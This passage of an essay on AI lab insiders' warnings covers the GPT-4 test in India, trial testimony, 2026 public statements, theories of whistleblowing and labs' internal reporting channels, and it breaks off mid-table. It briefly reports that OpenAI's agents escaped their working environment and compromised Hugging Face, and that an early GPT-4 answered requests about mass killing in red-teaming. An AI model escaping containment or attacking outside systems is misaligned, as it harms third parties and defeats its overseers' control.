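The signatures are better evidence than the remark because anyone can check them. Roose reports that the statement circulated inside several major labs, where some employees signed it. Few people at the leading labs had signed the March letter, which called on their employers to pause work for six months. The May statement made no specific demand and had the chief executives' support, so it was much safer to sign. The signatures show that by the end of May 2023 lab employees could say openly that AI might cause human extinction,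 but not that the signatories thought their own companies were moving too fast.

### The GPT-4 test in India

The best example of an insider's claim that a company denied and later evidence confirmed is about a test Microsoft ran in India in late 2022. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024, when he and other insiders published an open letter. In the version of the article published in The New Zealand Herald, he said that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing that some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. Someone had told him that the companies' joint safety board had not approved the test. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new version more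 widely.

Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this. He said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it.

At the time the claim looked weak. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and that Microsoft denied it. It added that anyone hoping for startling allegations would probably be disappointed, though the insiders' confidentiality agreements might explain why they had given so few details.

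But Microsoft later confirmed that Kokotajlo was right about the model, and he also seems to have been right about the missing approval. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who writes that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety committee's approval. Hagey also reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

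An exchange between the chatbot and a user in India named Gupta is one public trace of the test. Fortune reported that when Gupta talked about sharing screenshots of it, the chatbot called this "a futile and desperate attempt". Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said of Roose's conversation that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but Microsoft had already had a chance to discover them in India. Semafor criticised the company for not revealing at first that it had run a test there, or what it might have learned.

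Kokotajlo's claim at first had the same weakness as Harris's account, because he was repeating what others had told him. But he named a country, a product and a missing approval, so people closer to the events could confirm or deny each detail. Harris has given no comparable detail from his callers. Kokotajlo's case also shows that a company's denial should not settle such a question.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified in May 2026 that GPT-4 had run in India before the safety board had evaluated it. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she said the model had not presented a huge risk, but she was concerned about the precedent because OpenAI needed reliable procedures before its models became more powerful.

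Kokotajlo also said that in 2023 he told Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety" and spend less effort on improving its models. Altman seemed to agree, he said, but little changed. This was internal dissent about the race in the same year as the calls. Kokotajlo described it publicly only after he left, so this account relies on his memory.

### Testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

Campbell gave her evidence in Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the company's charitable mission. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that on 7 May the jury heard from a former safety employee, an expert on nonprofit governance and a board member who had voted to dismiss Altman. Each suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission.

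The most serious testimony about safety reviews came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) relays a report of her recorded deposition, in which she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she said "no". This may be the GPT-4 Turbo episode that Musk's lawyer had asked an expert witness to assume had happened. If so, her testimony gives the claim more support than the lawyer's question alone.

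Murati and Campbell testified under penalty of perjury, unlike Harris's callers. Murati now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab, and may benefit if OpenAI looks bad. Not all of Campbell's testimony helped Musk, because OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI. The jury rejected Musk's $150 billion claim (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's change from its original nonprofit structure, so the verdict does not show whether the jurors believed the testimony about safety.

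### The public statements of September 2026

By 2026 some insiders were saying under their own names what Harris had attributed to anonymous callers. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, announced his resignation on 8 September. His post drew more than 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that executives and senior researchers often choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but "I hear the same people express fear privately."

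Harris made much the same claim in November 2025, but his examples were second-hand. Coxon, who had worked at two of the leading labs, says he heard these people himself. But like Harris, he did not name them.

Two senior colleagues supported him the same night. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (how to make AI systems act as people intend), replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads research on supervising very capable AI systems, wrote that AI killing all humans "could happen in the next few years".

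Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* opened by saying the three had warned that AI could destroy humanity "this decade". That is close to what Coxon wrote, but Hubinger's estimate runs to about 2036 and Marks gave no end date. All three agree that extinction is possible and that people at the company take the possibility seriously.

Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If this is true, the fear is not limited to junior staff with a partial view. But it is one manager's impression, and someone who works on controlling AI probably spends much of the day with colleagues who worry about it. All three men had worked at the same company, and two were responding to the third, so their statements are not independent.

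People at OpenAI expressed similar alarm. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that month that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", Axios reported. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September, wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies built it without better alignment. Axios's journalists said they had been talking for months with dozens of people inside the two companies, who sounded "increasingly spooked".

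These statements are weak evidence about January 2023, because by September 2026 the people who made them had new reasons to be afraid. In August, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment they were meant to work in and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused part of its model development in response.

They also don't show how many employees agree. A survey of randomly chosen lab staff would be the best way to find out, but the available figures come from people who chose to speak up, such as the 18 who spoke to Bloomberg or the 1,300 who, according to Harris, signed the 2026 letter for slower development. By contrast, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, the vast majority of employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Platformer took this as a preference for a more commercial company, but noted that the employees' shares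 in such a company would be worth millions of dollars. The threat may therefore reflect money and loyalty more than the employees' view of the risks.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Brian Merchant, a technology columnist, argued in March 2023 that a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) quotes his view that for someone in Altman's position "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI "serves your marketing strategy". An essay in Undark likewise argued that AI scientists can make their work look important by persuading the public that it might end human existence. The essay also argued that a promise to reduce extinction risk would lead to vague papers and workshops, which would cost far less than repairing the damage AI already does to jobs, equality and the environment.

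Another version of the objection is about regulation. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suggested in May 2023 that the extinction statement might be connected with AI executives' calls for more regulation, and noted that the nonprofit behind the statement had opaque funding. Social media companies had earlier asked for rules and then helped write them. In 2026 critics of Anthropic and OpenAI argued that the companies were exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and invite rules that would benefit established companies. Anthropic was then weeks away from a public share sale that might value it at $2 trillion.

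Coxon's statement that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" is weak evidence, because a marketer would say the same. What each person risked or lost by giving a warning is more useful evidence. Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, although he thought the refusal could cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI later said that it would not take back such shares, but he did not know that when he refused, so his refusal is hard to explain as an attempt to sell OpenAI's products.

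The Google reviewers and testers complained that Bard gave false and dangerous answers, which would not have helped promote it. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence is more ambiguous. Axios reports that many people took his post for either a disastrous gaffe or calculated fear marketing. It sided with neither view, noting that prominent figures in AI had been giving similar odds of extinction for years. Hinton, for instance, has put them at 10% to 20%.

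The objection is strongest against executives, who can warn of catastrophe and keep building AI. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote in September 2026 that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals in Massachusetts and other states to require outside audits. That effort is a good reason to doubt the company's sincerity, but it is hard to reconcile with the theory that AI companies issue warnings in order to be regulated, unless they want weak rules and oppose strong ones.

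The private warnings that Harris describes are the hardest to explain as marketing, because the public hears about a confidential call only if the listener repeats it. The callers wanted Harris to raise awareness, so they may have expected publicity. But the talk that followed called for slower deployment, which would have delayed their employers' products.

These employees could be sincere and still be wrong. Axios admitted that the Anthropic researchers' warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", but thought it reckless to dismiss people who could see unreleased models. That access is a good reason to believe an employee's report of what such a model did in a test, but a much weaker reason to accept a figure such as Hubinger's 10%, which depends on AI systems that nobody has built yet.

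## What counts as whistleblowing, and when it is justified

Scholars disagree about what counts as whistleblowing, mainly about who has to receive the information and whether it must expose wrongdoing. Harris's callers are hard to classify on both counts, because they spoke in confidence to a nonprofit and nothing they reportedly described was a crime.

### Near and Miceli's definition, and Jubb's

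Researchers most often use a definition that the American management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli gave in *Organizational Dissidence* in 1985. By their definition, a current or former member of an organisation blows the whistle by revealing "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" that the employer controls to a person or body that "may be able to effect action".

The discloser must be a current or former member of the organisation, or at least work under its control, which would include contractors. The discloser must also lack the authority to stop the practice, so a chief executive who cancels a dangerous project isn't blowing the whistle. The practice must be wrong in at least one of the three ways. Finally, the listener must have some prospect of doing something about it, so a complaint to a friend doesn't count unless the friend is in a position to act.

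"Illegitimate" has a technical meaning here, taken from the sociologist Max Weber. An activity is legitimate if the organisation's members and society accept that the organisation has the authority to carry it out. Near and Miceli give the example of firms that once made employees buy the firms' own products. Employees no longer accept such a rule, so it is no longer legitimate.

Peter Jubb wanted a narrower definition. Jubb (1999), in *Whistleblowing*, called it "a dissenting act of public accusation against an organisation", one that cannot be performed without disloyalty. His definition has six elements, which Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, explains as follows:

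- **Act:** someone intentionally releases information.
- **Actor:** that person has, or once had, privileged access to the organisation's information.
- **Subject:** the information is about wrongdoing that somebody is deliberately hiding.
- **Target:** the accusation is against an organisation.
- **Recipient:** an outside body that could remedy the wrong receives the information.
- **Outcome:** the information enters the public domain.

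Motive plays no part in Jubb's definition, so an employee who wants revenge can qualify. But Jubb requires that the person choose freely to disclose, which seems to exclude an auditor whose job is to report fraud. Near and Miceli include such auditors. Jubb's definition is narrower because he thinks a whistleblower openly opposes the organisation, unlike an informer, who may trade an accusation for a shorter prison sentence. Delmas doubts that accusation separates the two, since informers sometimes accuse people out of conviction, but she agrees that a whistleblower must dissent.

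### Exit, voice and some neighbouring acts

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is going wrong. Exit means leaving it, and voice means speaking up to change it. Near and Miceli treat whistleblowing as a kind of voice.

Internal dissent is also voice, and for Near and Miceli it can be whistleblowing too if the employee alleges a wrong and tells someone besides their immediate supervisor. They leave open whether reporting only to the supervisor is really so different. An employee who merely suggests improvements to something they dislike is not whistleblowing. A researcher who tells a manager that a launch date is unwise has dissented without alleging any wrong.

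Resignation in protest is exit. If the researcher leaves without speaking out, the public learns nothing and the company loses a critic. Many people do both, as Kokotajlo did when he left OpenAI and then described the test in India. Near and Miceli include former employees in their definition of whistleblowers, so someone who resigns can still be one, though resigning alone is not enough.

An employee can blow the whistle without leaking anything, by taking a concern to the board through an approved channel. Some leaks, like that of Altman's "Code Red" memo, aren't whistleblowing because they expose no wrongdoing.

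Expert opinion is harder to separate from whistleblowing because insiders are often experts too. When Hinton says AI may be dangerous, he draws on decades of research, and a scientist who had never worked at Google could have reached the same view from published papers. The philosopher John Boatright's definition of whistleblowing, quoted in *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media*, requires "non-public information", which an opinion alone does not contain.

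Some scholars also exclude collective action from whistleblowing. De Maria, in *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters*, defines whistleblowing as an individual act and protest as a group one. By that standard, the 1,300 lab employees who reportedly signed a letter in 2026 were protesters. The distinction is useful for studying tactics, but it doesn't reliably indicate what was disclosed, because a group can reveal a hidden fact as well as one person can.

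### Five people with something to report

Suppose a lab promised the public a safety review of every new model, then secretly released one without a review. Four employees know this, and each tells someone different. A fifth person, a researcher, resigns and posts a warning about AI in general.

The employee who phones a nonprofit in confidence has inside knowledge of a broken promise, so the doubt is whether telling a nonprofit counts as whistleblowing. A nonprofit can't order a company to do anything. But Near and Miceli open their article with an employee who tells the press about flaws in a nuclear plant, and they treat this as an ordinary example of whistleblowing. If a newspaper may be able to effect action, so may a nonprofit that can reach the public and officials. An Australian parliamentary committee took a stricter view in *Disclosures to third parties*, which describes the media,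 members of parliament, unions and private legal advisers as bodies that cannot effect action in response to a disclosure. The same would presumably apply to a campaigning nonprofit.

Under Jubb's definition, the call is not whistleblowing because the information has not become public. If the nonprofit announces it a month later, the call may become whistleblowing, although the caller has done nothing more. This is an awkward result of defining whistleblowing by its outcome. Harris's talk is awkward for a different reason, because his audience learned that insiders were worried but not what any of them had seen.

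An employee who emails the board reaches people with the power to dismiss the chief executive. Near and Miceli would count the email as whistleblowing, but Jubb would not, because directors aren't outsiders. The evidence favours the wider definition here. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 well-known cases from 1978 to 2020. Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation, and at least 83% of the final reports went outside it. Counting only outside reports would therefore leave out the start of many of these cases.

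The researcher who **resigns and posts a general warning** has the largest audience but the least to disclose. Jubb's definition requires information that somebody is hiding, and a general warning contains none. It is less clear whether Near and Miceli's definition covers such a warning. Coxon's statement that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI "is acting responsibly" accuses them of something immoral, but without facts it gives the reader little to act on. His remark about fears that executives voice only in private comes closer to a disclosure, because outsiders could not have observed this, and keeping those fears private is wrong if the aim is to mislead the public.

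The employee who gives a reporter a document has leaked it. Whether this is also whistleblowing depends on what the document contains. Leaking a record of the skipped review would meet Near and Miceli's definition. It would also meet Jubb's once the story appeared, if a newspaper has the potential to remedy the wrong. Leaking a confidential product plan would meet neither definition.

Many people would regard an employee who **files a report with a regulator** as the clearest example of a whistleblower. A regulator can investigate and may be able to impose penalties, though only if some rule covers the missing review. But a confidential report isn't public, so on a strict reading of Jubb's outcome condition, the employee hasn't blown the whistle until the regulator publishes something. Delmas softens the condition by treating publicity, in a broad sense, as the intended outcome. That is more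 sensible, because otherwise whether the employee had blown the whistle would depend on whether an official buried the report.

A third definition comes from the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International. As *Whistleblowing in financial practice* summarises it, the disclosure may be about "corrupt, illegal, fraudulent or hazardous activities", and the discloser need only believe that the recipient can act. Harris's callers apparently believed this, since he says they asked him to use his connections in Washington.

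| Case | Near and Miceli | Jubb | Transparency International |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee phones a nonprofit in confidence | Yes, if the nonprofit may be able to act | No, unless the information becomes public | Yes, if the caller believes the nonprofit can act |
| Employee emails the board | Yes | No, because the board is internal | Yes |
| Researcher resigns and posts a general warning | Doubtful, because no particular practice is named | No, because nothing hidden is revealed | Arguable, if the work is hazardous |
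| Employee gives a reporter a document about the skipped review | Yes | Yes, once it is published | Yes |
| Employee files a report with a regulator | Yes | Only if the report becomes public | Yes |

### Is a general fear enough?

The skipped review was an easy example because the lab had broken a promise. Most warnings since 2023 have been about the technology itself, which companies can legally build and many people want to buy.

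Near and Miceli's definition of whistleblowing could cover such warnings, although it excludes attempts to change an organisation's legitimate actions. They write that the whistleblower judges what is illegitimate, and that whistleblowing may occur if "some segment" of the members considers an activity illegitimate. A frightened minority at a lab could meet that test, but so could almost anyone with a sincere moral objection to their employer's business, and Near and Miceli probably did not intend the definition to be that broad.

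Other definitions explicitly include danger. James's definition in *Whistleblowing* (1980) covers "socially harmful" activities as well as illegal ones. A European definition quoted in *The role of whistleblowers in protecting the safety and integrity of the food supply* covers anyone who reports "a threat or harm to the public interest" that they know about through work. According to *Structures and practices of whistleblowing in healthcare*, whistleblowing laws often treat risks to patient safety as wrongdoing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes the view that whistleblowers can help in "identifying systemic risks" as well as misconduct.

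This wider definition is useful because new technology often becomes dangerous before anyone has written a rule about it. A definition limited to broken rules would be least useful when the public knew least. But the wider definition also makes the word lose much of its force. If a sincere belief in danger is enough, an employee who thinks that slowing AI would delay cures and lead to deaths can claim to be a whistleblower too.

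A case from the tobacco industry suggests how to distinguish whistleblowing from other warnings. Jeffrey Wigand was a researcher at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson. CFA Institute's *The Responsibility to Lie and the Obligation to Report* (2013) recounts that in 1993 he exposed the industry's cover-up of research proving that tobacco smoke was harmful. Selling cigarettes was lawful, and people had argued about their dangers for decades. Wigand was a whistleblower because he had evidence that the industry had concealed what it knew.

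An AI researcher could do something similar by showing that a lab had hidden a dangerous test result, broken its own safety policy or told a regulator something false. A warning that AI may one day escape human control, which the heads of the labs have given themselves, is much harder to call a disclosure of wrongdoing.

Harris's callers told him about a jump in capability that was news to outsiders, but making a better model isn't wrong in itself. Their charge that the race was out of control was an accusation, but a newspaper reader could have made it too. If they had said that a particular company was about to release a particular model without adequate tests, they would have been using inside information to accuse the company of wrongdoing. As Harris tells it, the calls were whistleblowing under the European definition and possibly under Near and Miceli's, but not under Jubb's.

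Beri and Baker point out that someone developing an AI system may struggle to tell, before its release, whether they have reasonable cause to believe it is high-risk. They propose that a government whistleblower office include a body to advise people in this position.

### De George's conditions

Whether an act counts as whistleblowing does not determine whether it is right. A confidential call could be admirable even if it falls outside Jubb's definition, and a clear case of whistleblowing could do more harm than good.

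The philosopher Richard De George proposed the best-known rules for deciding when whistleblowing is justified. He was writing about engineers and other employees of large companies who want to go public about an unsafe product. In the version reproduced in Lee's *DeGeorge's Conditions*, they may do so if the product will do "serious and considerable" harm, they have told their superiors, and they have then exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board.

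He considers going public a duty only if two more conditions hold. The employee must have documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that the company is wrong. There must also be strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm.

A plausible rationale for these rules is that employees owe their employer some loyalty, so going public needs a justification, which preventing serious harm to others can provide. But the company may be willing to fix the problem once it understands it, and that would do less damage than going public, so the employee should first give it the chance. Speaking out may also ruin the employee's career, and people aren't normally obliged to make a huge sacrifice that will probably achieve nothing. CIO Wiki gives this as the reason an employee need not attempt whistleblowing that is unlikely to succeed.

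De George requires documents only for whistleblowing to be a duty, so a caller without them can still meet his conditions for it to be permissible. Harris's callers may have failed the condition about using internal channels first. Harris hasn't said whether they complained to their managers before calling him. De George's rules are about going public, and a confidential call usually does less damage to the company, so perhaps a caller doesn't need to try as hard to resolve the concern internally. But the call still breaks a confidence, and the company deserves some chance to respond.

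This condition is hard to meet when time is short. OpenAI released GPT-4 about two months after the calls, and an employee who went first to a manager, then to an executive, then to the board might have finished too late. The channels may also be risky. Martin (2025), in *Don't Blow the Whistle!*, argues that openly telling people in authority is usually disastrous for the whistleblower and for the effort to stop the wrongdoing, and recommends considering a leak instead. Delmas, writing about government secrets, requires lawful attempts first "unless they would be useless". The exception is reasonable, but an impatient employee will be inclined to think it applies.

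De George's demand for documents suits a complaint about a skipped review, since emails and calendars can show whether the review took place. But it doesn't suit a forecast such as Hubinger's, because the experts disagree and no document could convince every impartial observer of his estimate. If the condition were applied literally, nobody would have a duty to warn of an unprecedented disaster until it had begun. The condition works better if employees must document the facts, such as what a model did in a test, and then need only a reasonable argument that those facts point to danger.

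Lawyers use a less demanding test. Tom Devine, an expert on whistleblower protection, described this "reasonable belief" standard to Canadian legislators in testimony recorded on openparliament.ca. The whistleblower must sincerely believe the claim, and peers with similar knowledge and experience must be able to agree with it, even if they don't. A fear about advanced AI easily meets this standard because many researchers share it. But many others reject it, so meeting the standard shows that the belief is reasonable but not that it is true.

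The greater difficulty for a caller without documents is that the lack of evidence limits what the listener can do next. *A justification of whistleblowing* lists truthfulness, informativeness and evidence as three constraints on a justified disclosure. An undocumented call may be true and informative, but the listener has only the caller's word for it. That is enough to look for a second source or question the company, but it is a weak basis for telling the public that the claim is correct.

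The requirement of success is hardest to meet when the danger is a race between companies. Publicity might well force one lab to carry out a review it had skipped, but it is unlikely to stop several companies from competing. *The De George Criteria* gives a later version of the rules, from 1990, which requires only "a reasonable chance of success". Even this is a lot to ask of one employee, given that Harris and Raskin's talk reached millions of people without slowing deployment.

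Delmas thinks disclosing state secrets can be justified when they concern policies the public ought to know about and debate, even if the policies are not criminal. On this view, a disclosure succeeds, at least in part, when an informed debate takes place. Citizens have a weaker claim to know an AI company's plans than their government's. The argument applies best to companies when their decisions could endanger people who never agreed to the risk.

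For most fears about future AI, then, De George's rules permit an employee to speak but do not require it. Some philosophers think this is right. *Whistleblowing, ethics of* (Boot, 2022) asks whether whistleblowing is supererogatory, meaning good but beyond the call of duty, because whistleblowers so often lose their jobs or worse. *Whistle-Blowing and Morality* (Bouville, 2008) likewise argues that morality must allow people to stay silent when the retaliation is so severe.

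### Davis and complicity

Michael Davis, another philosopher, thinks De George is mistaken about the source of the duty. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* quotes his observation that whistleblowers "are generally deeply involved in the activity they reveal". On his account, their duty comes from their own part in the wrong, rather than from a bystander's ability to prevent a harm.

The argument starts from the premise that people should not take part in serious wrongdoing. An employee who works willingly for an otherwise legitimate organisation takes part if their work contributes to its wrongdoing. If their work will keep contributing unless they reveal what they have learned on the job, they must reveal it. Davis adds that this duty applies only if the employee believes, correctly and with good reason, that the organisation is doing serious wrong and that their own work contributes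 to it.

An engineer who helped build a model that the lab then released dishonestly has a duty to say so, even if nobody listens. This view suits an industry in which one person's disclosure may change little. It also explains why the engineer, having helped build the model, has a stronger duty than a colleague who only overheard the same facts.

A researcher's code and ideas can stay in a model after the researcher resigns, so resigning does not always end their contribution to it. When it doesn't, Davis's argument gives the former employee a reason to speak out as well as leave.

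The theory has two weaknesses. First, Beri and Baker judged that only 20% to 33% of their whistleblowers were complicit in what they exposed, which doesn't fit the claim that whistleblowers are generally deeply involved. Their sample is small and consists of famous cases, and Davis's idea of contributing to a wrong may be broader than theirs. Even so, complicity can't be the whole explanation. Second, the theory doesn't explain why governments encourage and reward whistleblowers, which makes more sense if the point of whistleblowing is to protect other people.

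The other weakness, which matters more for AI, is that Davis's account requires serious moral wrongdoing, whereas De George's requires only serious harm. An employee who thinks a lab is being careless with other people's lives can appeal to either. But if the lab is acting reasonably in a dangerous field, there is no wrong to be complicit in, and only De George's account applies to the danger. Whether Davis's account covers the callers of January 2023 therefore depends on whether it was wrong to join the race at all. People at the labs have disagreed about that, and some have said that a careful company should compete because otherwise only careless ones would be left.

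### The case for keeping quiet

The oldest objection to whistleblowing is that it is disloyal. Jubb treats disloyalty as part of the definition. An employee who has accepted a salary, colleagues' trust and access to secrets does owe something in return. Near and Miceli warn that a company that tolerates every challenge to its managers' right to decide may end in "chaos and anarchy", though they add that a whistleblower's information can also make the company work better.

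The usual reply is that loyalty has limits. Bouville cites the code of an American engineering society, which puts public health, safety and welfare before duty to the employer. The code is a useful precedent, although an AI researcher may not belong to a profession with a similar rule. An employee may also be loyal to a company's stated mission and think its managers have abandoned that mission.

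Promises are harder to set aside than feelings of loyalty. Lab employees usually agree to keep secrets, and a promise would mean little if people could drop it whenever they disagreed with their employer. But Delmas finds it implausible that a promise binds regardless of its content. The CFA Institute describes Wigand as choosing between two binding ethical obligations, so that he could meet one only by violating the other. On this view, a justified whistleblower still breaks a real obligation, which is a reason to reveal no more than necessary.

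Trade secrets give a company a legitimate advantage over its rivals, and revealing them could defeat an AI whistleblower's purpose. An employee who is worried about an AI race and reveals how a new model achieved its results may help competitors catch up. Even learning that a method works may encourage them to try it. But *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that whistleblowers may be an appropriate remedy where trade secrecy and the opacity of AI systems hinder disclosure. An employee can often report that a company skipped a test without explaining how the model works.

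Evidence of a risk can itself be dangerous to publish. In GPT-4's red teaming, for example, an early version answered requests about mass killing. The transcripts would have been good evidence of risk, but unwise to make public. Delmas requires serious precautions to reduce the harm a disclosure could do. A regulator or a board can read such material without publishing it, so an employee should give it to one of them before giving it to a reporter. If neither can be trusted to act, the employee can still tell a reporter that the model failed the tests, without sharing its answers.

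The employee may also be mistaken. Someone on one team may not know that another team has already fixed the problem, and a few colleagues with similar worries can easily convince one another that they are right. The risk of a mistaken leak grows with the number of people who know a secret, so a harmful leak can be likely even if each of them is careful. Suppose that a hundred employees know a secret that ought to stay secret, and that each has a 2% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

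This is a strong argument for asking other people first, but a much weaker one for silence, because employees who each assume that somebody else will speak can leave a real danger unreported. The harm from a mistake also depends on who hears the warning. Wrongly reporting a problem to the board or a regulator leads to an unnecessary inquiry, but an employee who publishes a dangerous document can't take it back.

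Companies also worry that whistleblowers have bad motives. Beri and Baker found signs of a grudge in at least a third of their cases and signs of a moral motive in at least 87%, which means many whistleblowers must have had both. A grudge is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but it has no bearing on whether the lab skipped its review.

*Whistleblowing*, a working paper from the University of Waikato, argues that ideally, good management would make external whistleblowing unnecessary. This is probably right when the concern is a skipped review, since a manager who learns of it in time can order the review. But if employees fear the race between companies, their manager can slow only their own company.

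## Raising a concern inside the company

An employee who discovers that a lab has skipped a safety review usually tells a manager first. If that fails, the employee can take the concern to a safety committee, a hotline, the compliance or legal staff, and finally the board. OpenAI has published the most detailed description of this process, while some other labs have published almost nothing.

### From the manager to the board

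Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff should normally raise safety concerns in ordinary work discussions of research, products and launches, because OpenAI believes that judging such concerns requires a lot of context. The manager decides how to handle a concern at this step. OpenAI expects managers to listen and to pass serious issues on promptly, but it sets no deadline for an answer. A manager under pressure to release a product can block a concern by keeping quiet about it, so it matters that employees may take it to someone above their manager at any time.

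A concern about a particular model may reach the committee that reviews models before release. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group, which advises the company's leaders. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly rating of AI companies, urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the group. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement. The dispute over Bard in March 2023 arose during such a review, when a director reportedly removed her reviewers' recommendation to block the launch. Such a committee reports to executives, and the employee who raised the concern may not learn its decision until the model is released.

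An employee who would rather not be identified can use a hotline. OpenAI introduced one, the Integrity Line, in April 2024. Employees can call or write to it anonymously at any hour, and the company says it has no access to data that would reveal who they are. Staff can ask follow-up questions through the same system. But the details of a report can still identify the employee, especially if only a few people have worked on the model. Every report goes to OpenAI's Compliance team, which decides how to handle it.

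Compliance's response depends on how it classifies the report. It treats a breach of the law or of company policy as misconduct, which leads to an investigation. OpenAI aims to acknowledge such a report within two business days and, barring unusual circumstances, to give the employee an update within 30 days. Investigators collect documents and interview people, then agree on the outcome with "the appropriate manager". After some kinds of complaint, including complaints of retaliation, they may check on the employee 30 to 45 days later.

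OpenAI handles safety concerns through a lighter process, which it says is not a formal investigation. Compliance consults experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, it can close the matter as a business or policy decision. Otherwise it can pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Compliance tells a person who reported anonymously when the review is over, but OpenAI sets no deadline for this in its rules on safety concerns.

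Whether a skipped review is misconduct or a safety concern could matter a great deal to the employee reporting it, who may have no way of knowing which it is. It is misconduct if a manager deliberately broke OpenAI's safety rules, but probably just a safety concern if the manager misread them.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for treating safety concerns separately. An investigator can find out whether someone falsified a test result, but not whether a model is too dangerous to release. A company that investigated every disagreement about risk would also release very little. The review's weakness is that it examines only how leaders reached a decision. If they had all the facts and still chose badly, Compliance may find nothing to correct.

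An OpenAI employee has little control over whether a concern reaches the board. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit project that advises lab insiders, found neither a right of appeal nor a direct route to the board's safety committee in the company's policy (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026). OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that staff can report to a board member or committee, but the policy does not list the board among the places to report. This leaves it unclear whether a researcher with a complaint about the chief executive could take it to the board.

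### What the other labs publish

In December 2025 Anthropic became the second major lab to publish a reporting policy. It covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of powerful models. Other misconduct falls under internal policies that Anthropic has not published. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), employees could report anonymously through a system supplied by NAVEX. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they were about Kaplan. In February 2026 Anthropic added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

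Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, knows the safety rules well, but he would be judging complaints about work he is partly responsible for. The scope is also narrower than OpenAI's, and it changes whenever Anthropic rewrites the rules. Once the company withdraws a commitment, employees can no longer report a breach of it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and the Future of Life Institute criticised an earlier revision for weakening the company's commitment to pause. Anthropic told the institute that staff may also report credible dangers that break no specific rule, presumably under the internal policies.

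Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Google's published code of conduct describes several reporting channels and forbids retaliation. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company said that staff could take concerns to the board or a dedicated ethics officer, would have a final outcome within 90 days, and could turn to regulators if Google missed its deadlines. It reported no changes in 2026. On paper, these promises are stronger than OpenAI's, but outsiders cannot check them against the policy itself.

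Meta also keeps its main policy internal and summarises it in its code of conduct. By mid-2026 it was developing a procedure for reports of catastrophic risk or breaches of its AI safety framework. The reports will go to an internal governance body, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, so Meta's top AI executive will receive complaints about the company's AI work.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX bought in February 2026, had no public whistleblowing policy. It told the institute in late 2025 that its internal policy covered violations of the law, but it did not tick the boxes for breaches of its safety framework or for other serious safety concerns. An employee who thought a lawful model was dangerous would apparently have had no right to use the policy.

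| Company | Public document | Safety concerns covered | Who receives reports | Route to the board | Former staff and contractors |
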